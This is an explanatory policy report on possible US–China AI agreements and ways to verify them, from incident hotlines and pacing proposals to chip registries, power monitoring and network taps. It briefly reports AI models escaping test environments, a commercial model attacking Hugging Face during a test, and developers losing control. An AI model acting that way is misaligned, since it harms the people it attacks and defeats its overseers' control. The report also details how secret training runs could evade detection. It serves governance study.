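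This progress was slow. Talks on START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, began in June 1982 (Holmes 1989, *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START*). Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. AI might fully automate its own development in much less time than the twelve and a half years between the start of talks and the treaty taking effect.

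Governments also had motives that a model of cheating and monitoring leaves out. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that President Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their shared dominance over other countries. The United States and China might likewise find a joint AI limit more attractive if it kept other countries from catching up.

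Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its opponents want to overturn it. Gan's model partly answers this objection, since rivals in it don't need the same goals as long as each does better by complying. But the model also requires both sides to act when they catch a violation, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

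That reluctance could cause an AI agreement to fail. If China expected the United States to respond to only half of the violations it found, the chance of catching a violation within the first 12 months would have to be 64% instead of 32%. That much monitoring would cost about 2.3, more than the 1.5 gained from cooperating, so the agreement could not hold even at the start.

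## Agreements that governments could reach

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of their agreements so far would slow AI development, but they could build on this one. Possible next steps range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require either country to give up very little, to plans to halt frontier training for years.

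The smaller agreements compare as follows:

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What someone must check | Who must join | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some secrecy about accidents | Whether a country reported what it knew | United States and China | Both governments announced a channel |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Fully autonomous major attacks | Military command systems | United States and China | A US official reported an agreement |
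| Ban on AI for biological weapons | Almost nothing, unless it restricts downloadable models | Developers' safeguards | Every country with a capable developer | Amodei proposed it at the UN |
| Shared testing before release | Some secrecy about what models can do | Whether developers release the model they tested | United States, China and their main developers | US officials expect to exchange methods |
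| Speed limit on automated AI research | Some research speed | How companies use models internally | United States and China | One company has a 14-day wait |

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, in which specialists assessed the May visit, describes the new channels for dialogue as promising but uncertain.

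The September meeting produced the firmest result. Both governments said afterwards that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House added that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

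Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on a list of events to report, such as the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar list for AI might include a developer losing control of a model or a model attacking computers in the other country.

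In July, OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test. Governments can only report incidents they know about, so the channel would work much better if companies had to report such incidents to their governments quickly. The channel also requires the other government to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

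The results of the Shenzhen meeting are less certain because the main accounts come from American officials. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

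Bessent's account is plausible because Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. The promise Bessent described would cover far more, and its meaning would depend on what counts as a "major" military action. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect its command systems to check compliance. The promise would restrict only military uses of AI, so developers could keep building more capable models.

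Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. On the day he met Xi, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

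The United States can restrict China's access to chips and still keep a channel open for reporting AI incidents, because neither country has to give up anything important to warn the other about accidents. A limit on development would be much harder to agree on, because China would have to hold back its research while US restrictions were also reducing its supply of chips.

### Banning narrow, dangerous uses

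Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order: placing outside evaluators inside companies, setting common limits among democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. The international part begins with a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持*, 2026). Countries would then test models for hacking and biological risks before release. A worldwide limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be a much harder step.

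Amodei also proposed the biological weapons ban to the UN Security Council, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids governments to develop such weapons, so neither would lose a legal right by agreeing to the ban. Trump told the UN in 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI, so the ban is one of the few international limits his administration might support.

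The convention also shows that violations can go undetected under a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after joining. Negotiators later worked on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections could expose commercial and defense secrets.

One danger Amodei described to the Council was that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. A promise by governments not to do so themselves would barely reduce that danger. Governments would have to make developers prevent their models from giving dangerous assistance, which would probably be harder for China than for the United States. American developers can block dangerous requests to their closed models, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with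 some extra training.

China could ask developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or to keep the most capable models closed. Either would be a real sacrifice, because China wants its open models to spread. Countries beyond the two leading ones would also need to join the ban, since one capable model from a developer elsewhere could undermine it.

### Testing models before release

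The American and Chinese governments already have ways to examine models before public release, though the American scheme is voluntary. Bessent's remarks in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* covered exchanging testing practices and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". If the two countries compared their methods, they could at least learn whether they are testing for the same dangers.

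Sharing the results would be more sensitive. If one government reported that a model could break into a common type of industrial software, it would warn the other government but also tell it about a possible weapon. The two governments could agree on the tests and report only whether each model passed. But each would then have to trust that the other ran the tests honestly, and that the developer released the same model it had submitted.

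The United States would give up more than China in shared testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested Chinese models without China's help, because anyone can download them. Chinese officials can't download the strongest American models, so shared tests would give them information they now lack. That may make Washington reluctant and Beijing more interested.

A test before release does little to slow a company that uses the model internally. Amodei's proposal for American companies would add checkpoints during development. In 凤凰网's example, a model can break out of most common test environments. Before making it more capable, its developer would have to show that it would not readily escape, take over large numbers of machines or carry out real attacks. If the United States and China adopted the same checkpoint, shared testing would limit development.

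### A speed limit on AI that improves itself

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, which is the closest thing so far to a limit on the speed of AI development. The company is also delaying the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Neither measure binds other companies or countries.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In his scenario, self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude, and a 14-day wait for each would add at most 12 weeks in total. The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

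Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on how much China learns from American work. In Gan's example, China starts 100 points behind and gains 13 points a month, mostly through diffusion. If the United States also gains 13 points a month, the gap stays at 100 points.

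Suppose a speed limit halves both countries' own research but China can still copy 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. The gap would shrink until China's total progress matched America's again. With research speeds otherwise constant, it would settle at these levels:

| Policy | Points the US gains per month | Points China gains per month from its own research | Share of the gap China copies per month | Final gap in points | Final gap in months of US progress |
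|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed limit | 13.0 | 2.4 | 10.6% | 100 | 7.7 |
| US slows alone | 6.5 | 2.4 | 10.6% | 39 | 6.0 |
| Both slow | 6.5 | 1.2 | 10.6% | 50 | 7.7 |
| Both slow and copying halves | 6.5 | 1.2 | 5.3% | 100 | 15.4 |

With a shared limit, the American lead stays at 7.7 months, but the capability gap shrinks by half. Amodei's claim therefore holds for a president who mainly wants time to respond to a Chinese advance, but not for one who wants American cyberweapons or military systems to be as far ahead as possible. The United States could keep the whole capability gap if it also halved copying, perhaps through better security and tighter control of distillation.

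Amodei proposes talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". That protects the American lead but makes the offer less attractive to China, which would have to accept second place and a shortage of chips. China might agree if it feared that full-speed American research would leave it even further behind, or if the United States offered some chips in return.

A waiting period could also affect the two countries unequally. It would most slow a company whose newest model does much of its research, and would hardly slow one that relies on people and copied methods. A shared cap on research compute would avoid some of that problem, but China might object that American companies have more compute to begin with. The two governments could agree to limit the pace of AI development and still spend months arguing over how to measure it.

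### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is far more ambitious. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, develop AI at a controlled pace until 2035, and then pause development until 2040. The project presents the deal as part of a broader policy package.

During the six years before the pause, inspectors could practise at data centres still used to develop new models. Companies could also keep improving their products, which should make the deal easier to accept than an immediate halt. The two governments would have to agree on a safe pace of development in the meantime, and they would enter the pause with much more capable systems than today's.

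The timetable may be too slow. The group's estimates for when AI will fully automate coding range from the start of 2027 to 2030. With the earliest date, the 18-month dangerous period in its earlier example would be over by mid-2028, before the deal existed, while with the latest, the deal would begin in time to cover the whole period.

Under the plan, the president who takes office in January 2029 would negotiate the deal, which would then need support through at least two more presidential terms. The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program took years to negotiate, but Trump withdrew from it less than three years after it was reached. A treaty approved by the Senate might last longer, but approval would require a two-thirds majority.

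The group no longer favours waiting for an international deal before acting at home. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the stricter treaty described below. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the country would resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

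Lifland disagrees with Amodei's suggestion that the right choices could make the risk "very small" without relying much on international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and that an incident hotline and a few weeks of testing would be nowhere near enough.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

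The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop frontier training from the outset. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing one further. They would have to declare permitted runs above 10²² FLOP and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

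The limit is strict by current standards. It would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times the treaty's limit.

Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of maximum speed, would take about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² calculations and almost five years to reach the 10²⁴ at which training is banned. Twenty such clusters working together could reach the ban threshold in three months, so inspectors would also have to look for large collections of chips that had been split up.

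The treaty restricts research because better algorithms would weaken its compute limits. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about 31 months. Members would have to ban work that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. The ban could cover designing more efficient training methods, even by researchers who never trained a large model.

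A ban on publishing ideas about AI would be the hardest part of an agreement to enforce in a democracy. American law already restricts the publication of nuclear weapons designs. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. AI research is spread across universities and companies around the world, so a ban would probably face the same problem much more often, along with First Amendment challenges.

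The United States and China would lead the initial coalition, and other countries would join in stages. Chipmaking countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cooperate early, because otherwise members could not track new chips. Smaller countries might join in return for access to existing AI services, or because they also feared superintelligence.

The two plans have similar first members but ask for very different things:

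| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slow development enough to make advanced AI safer, then resume | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
| Main limits | Controlled development from 2029, then a pause from 2035 | Immediate caps on training, chip registration and bans on dangerous research |
| Members | United States and China at first, preferably more | A US–China coalition that other countries join in stages |
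| Duration | 11 years from the deal to the restart | No fixed end date |
| What each side gives up | Control over its own pace and possibly the secrecy of its AI research | Frontier training, much of its AI research and some freedom to own chips |
| What inspectors must check | The pace of permitted development, then compliance with the pause | The location and use of chips, and the work of researchers |
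| Progress so far | A published proposal | A published draft |

The treaty's limit is clearer because inspectors can count calculations, while controlled development requires judgement about what pace is safe. Plan A would require less at first and might win more support from companies. But its inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden frontier research, whereas the treaty would prohibit any large training run, whatever its purpose.

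The United States might particularly dislike the treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. American companies have spent heavily to gain more compute than their Chinese rivals, but a Chinese company needs only a modest data centre to train a model at the cap. The treaty would therefore remove most of the American advantage in training compute. The United States would keep part of its lead because it has stronger existing models and more chips to run them. According to the draft, governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

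### Why sceptics expect little

The United States and China would both suffer from uncontrolled AI, but both also see AI as a source of economic and military power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts ABC News interviewed thought modest steps were possible but did not expect substantial cooperation soon.

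Even a well-designed offer could fail because of distrust. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more American restrictions whatever happened, and the chip rules announced before Shenzhen will have strengthened that expectation. Many Americans would distrust a Chinese promise for similar reasons, particularly after the accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

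*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits artificial general intelligence badly, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that separates civilian from military uses. Such a cartel would be of limited help against accidents, since the models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a commercial developer and had no military purpose.

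The usual reply is that rivals who don't trust each other can still reach agreements if they can detect cheating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Regular talks between officials may also continue when relations between leaders worsen. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts announced in September could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai took a similar view of the May summit and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

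Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though rival executives have begun asking for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the executives. When Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf questions whether companies in that position should set the pace for everyone.

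An agreement between governments would at least take that decision away from the companies, and it might cost them less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to Parekh. The rise shows that investors can tolerate a mild limit, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a five-year pause.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume. Some of the people who say they are trapped in an AI arms race run the companies involved, so they can do more to stop it than an ordinary person could. They also say that AI could soon endanger humanity. If a few leading executives publicly agreed on terms, politicians would have an easier proposal to support. The executives would still need protection from antitrust lawsuits and an answer to Chinese competition.

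American policy may be the largest obstacle at the moment because Trump opposes strong regulation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, have joined calls for AI legislation but may face resistance from the White House. Congress could pass domestic rules that make a later agreement easier, but it cannot negotiate with China on the president's behalf.

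Even so, Trump's position has changed quickly. He agreed to the incident channel with Xi less than two weeks after his "hoax" remark. His administration has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that encourages companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's agreement with outside evaluators, according to Amodei.

Sceptics who prefer to keep racing also have to consider how China would react to losing the race. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. An agreement that prevented such a lead could reduce that danger, but it would require American leaders to give up pursuing a lead that some of them consider essential.

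### Which steps are plausible now

A list of reportable incidents is the most plausible next step. The US and Chinese governments have already accepted the channel, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials could start with two or three kinds of incident and a reporting deadline, such as 24 hours. They could exchange testing methods on a similar timetable.

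An agreement against AI-made biological weapons is plausible in 2027 if it repeats existing promises and asks governments to set basic safeguards. Restricting downloadable models would make negotiations much harder. Governments are less likely to agree to test the same models jointly, but an accident that crossed a border could change that. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it took effect a month later.

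A speed limit would need stronger evidence that AI was improving itself dangerously fast. If outside evaluators found that new models had greatly shortened the time needed to build their successors, the danger would be harder to dismiss as company marketing. A working limit in the United States would also help, because American negotiators could offer China a rule that American auditors had already tested. Leicht expects governments to attempt some form of pacing eventually, because progress alarms them or because incidents keep happening. If they haven't prepared, they may rush into a badly designed version.

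Plan A and the draft treaty are not plausible under either government's current policies. For that to change, leaders in both countries would probably have to believe that winning the race could destroy them too. A serious loss of control of an AI system might persuade them, especially if it happened despite good safeguards. But it could have the opposite effect if each government blamed the other, or if the rescue effort showed how useful a more powerful AI would be.

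The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows how quickly a narrow escape can change what governments will accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed a treaty in August 1963, ten months after the crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. It did not cover underground tests because the three governments could not agree on inspections, and they continued testing underground for decades.

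## Checking that each side complies

Few governments would hold back on AI development without some way to tell whether their rivals were doing the same, a limit that the negotiators of the 1963 test ban also faced.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that declared chips are being used as their owners say and that nobody is secretly running large numbers of chips. Both tasks start with hardware because chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

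### Counting the chips

An inspectorate would first ask each government to declare its AI chips, listing the serial number, owner and location of each. It would then compare the list with manufacturers' and sellers' records. The number of chips that inspectors find should equal the country's starting stock plus production and imports, minus exports and scrapped chips. Chips outside the inventory that inspectors can see are called undeclared compute.

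Tracking should work well for new chips because very few factories make them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, speculates that about three factories produce the main processors for all AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres.

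Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further work. Even a 1% error in the total would be about 200,000 chips.

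Inspectors also need to know whether a registered chip has moved. A server could send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari thinks both chip registries and location checks need more engineering but no scientific breakthrough.

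### Finding data centres

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public search for large data centres found sites holding only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although governments could look much harder.

Satellites are good at finding the largest data centres, mainly because the cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government were hiding it.

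Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips run day and night, while a typical business's average power use is about half its peak. Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power entering each area with the power its customers' meters recorded.

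A small cluster that shares a meter with a large business would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of buildings. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 sites that could hide 16 chips this way. A run of 10²⁶ operations lasting two years would need about 130 of these sites. With fewer than 3,000 random visits a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in that time. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

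Those figures hold only if every visit to a violating site uncovers the violation and the power data are accurate. An American regulator could demand the data from utilities and check them, but American inspectors in China would depend on records from a grid that the Chinese government controls. Two years is also a long time to take to find a violation, since in Gan's example a country has at most 12 months to respond before a secret advance becomes decisive.

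### How many chips a secret project would need

Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days it would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so:

chips needed = total operations / (3.1 × 10²¹)

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips. At Parshall's figure of roughly 1.6 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 51 MW, well within the range satellites can detect. A run of 10²⁴, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans training, would take about 320 chips and draw about half a megawatt.

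With the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency described earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would become much easier to train in secret:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Likely ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 51 MW | Satellites, power records, chip records |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8.6 MW | Power records, chip records; satellites may miss it |
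| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.4 MW | Power records if reliable, chip records, informants |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW | Mainly chip records and informants |

Within a year, the run would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The million chips that might be unaccounted for could support about 30 such runs at once today, and more than 1,000 in two years. A project that trained its model over a year would need only a quarter as many chips as one that finished in 90 days. But a 90-day run could start and finish between annual inspections, so inspectors would have to prepare for both long and short runs.

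The table assumes that research continues at its present pace. Parshall uses another researcher's assumption that algorithms would improve by only 50% a year under a strict treaty. Under that assumption, the number of chips needed would take more than 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about 31 months. This gives inspectors a strong reason to care about research as well as hardware.

### Checking what the chips are doing

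On-site inspection is ready to use. Inspectors can check serial numbers against the declaration, seal equipment and install cameras. Ansari warns that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Seals and a power meter may still be enough for chips that a country has agreed to switch off, but chips that stay on to serve customers need closer checks.

The simplest of these checks uses a power meter. In most large training runs, chips calculate and then exchange results in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for this cycle in a data centre's total power use. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

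A single compliant data centre would still set off about three false alarms a day at that rate. Monitoring for a whole day works better. Even against the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried, it caught at least 87% of runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made the operator use 93–267% more compute for the same result. But the power data came from simulations, and other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

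Network taps would provide more detail. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would record a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later choose a record, demand the original data, and use the hash to check that the operator had handed over the right data. The taps would not detect secret work that stayed inside the building, but they would make it harder to get the results out.

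*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes combining taps with recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the answers match. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of it. If 1% of the recorded tasks were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The system could be installed in existing data centres, avoiding the years it would take to replace millions of chips.

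Another approach is to make training impractical on chips reserved for inference. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while groups of chips that serve customers need to exchange very little. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore slow training much more than inference. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on such a retrofit, but developers are getting better at training with slow connections. Ansari considers chips with built-in connection limits speculative.

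With cryptographic attestation, each chip would sign a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. Nvidia already offers the basic technology on its H100 and B200 chips, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI providers it examined offered attestation through their main services. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began now.

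The ratings below mostly follow Ansari and Baker and colleagues:

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or diverted chips | Needs engineering | Poor records for older chips |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Power data | Large steady loads, possibly training | Ready for finding loads; experimental for identifying training | Needs honest meters |
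| On-site inspection | Whether equipment matches the declaration | Ready | Labour, and exposure of secrets |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs development and testing | Both sides must trust the equipment |
| Inference-only hardware | Nothing, but it makes training harder | Mostly unproven | Training methods that need less communication |
| Attestation | Which software a chip is running | Sold on some chips, but not secure enough against states | Tampering by the chip's owner |
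| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Nobody knows how often they would succeed |

Weak methods can be useful in combination. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. Two methods that each have an 18% chance of catching it would together have about a 33% chance, if they fail for unrelated reasons. Power meters and network taps might fail together if the same government tampered with both, so Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

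Few people have tried to defeat these systems under realistic conditions. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. Until there are more such tests, negotiators should be wary of relying on taps or attestation alone.

### Checking people and ideas

If an agreement also restricts research, counting chips is not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new techniques in two leading models using less compute than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale.

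Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research restrictions and considers whistleblowing and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them.

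Companies with the necessary skills would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. They might submit research plans in advance and host permanent auditors, just as every American nuclear power plant has hosted government inspectors since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and alert a person only if they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would make it harder for a secret project to use its discoveries on monitored chips.

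Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because companies and researchers would obey it, but calls the figure speculative. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, and automation would make them harder to detect because fewer people would be in a position to report them. If each person in a secret project had a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 people would do so is about 95%. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only ten people, that chance would fall to 26%.

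Some methods of checking compliance could severely invade privacy. One proposal is to scan all user prompts and AI model responses for signs of forbidden research. Others involve monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that report only violations would be less intrusive, but someone would still have to decide what counted as a violation. Rewards for whistleblowers are far less intrusive, so a government could start with those and see how well they worked.

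### Inspections and secrets

Most of these methods raise the fear of exposing secrets, which has often blocked arms control. Data centres hold customers' private data and model weights worth billions of dollars, and monitoring equipment could itself contain spying devices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes in its draft treaty that verification could leak sensitive information.

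Hashes offer a partial solution. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which the operator keeps the original data and the inspectors receive only signed hashes. If the inspectors want to check a record, the operator sends the original to a secure facility, which reports the result in a form that both sides agreed in advance. The inspectors might learn that a task matched its declaration without seeing the model or the customer's question.

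Both governments would have to trust that facility, which would be hard for rivals that suspect each other's hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by the University of Oxford, proposes building a data centre that all parties could verify. They could examine its parts before use, and two separate systems could run the same calculation to expose tampering. Governments would still need to keep some military data centres out of the scheme or open them to inspection, and they may find both unacceptable.

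The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by testing equipment together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about measurement. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites that experiment as a model. American and Chinese engineers could try out taps and meters on a data centre that ran only publicly available models, so neither side would risk much. IFP recommends using the new dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures.

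### The Biological Weapons Convention

Negotiators might try to avoid these disputes by agreeing on a ban without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no provision for routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member can veto an investigation.

The secret Soviet biological weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the real cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had the right to investigate. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program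 had existed.

In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, largely because the governments could not agree on access to military facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger rules. Its members must declare their facilities, and any of them can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. According to Scher, no country has ever used that right. It may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to resist.

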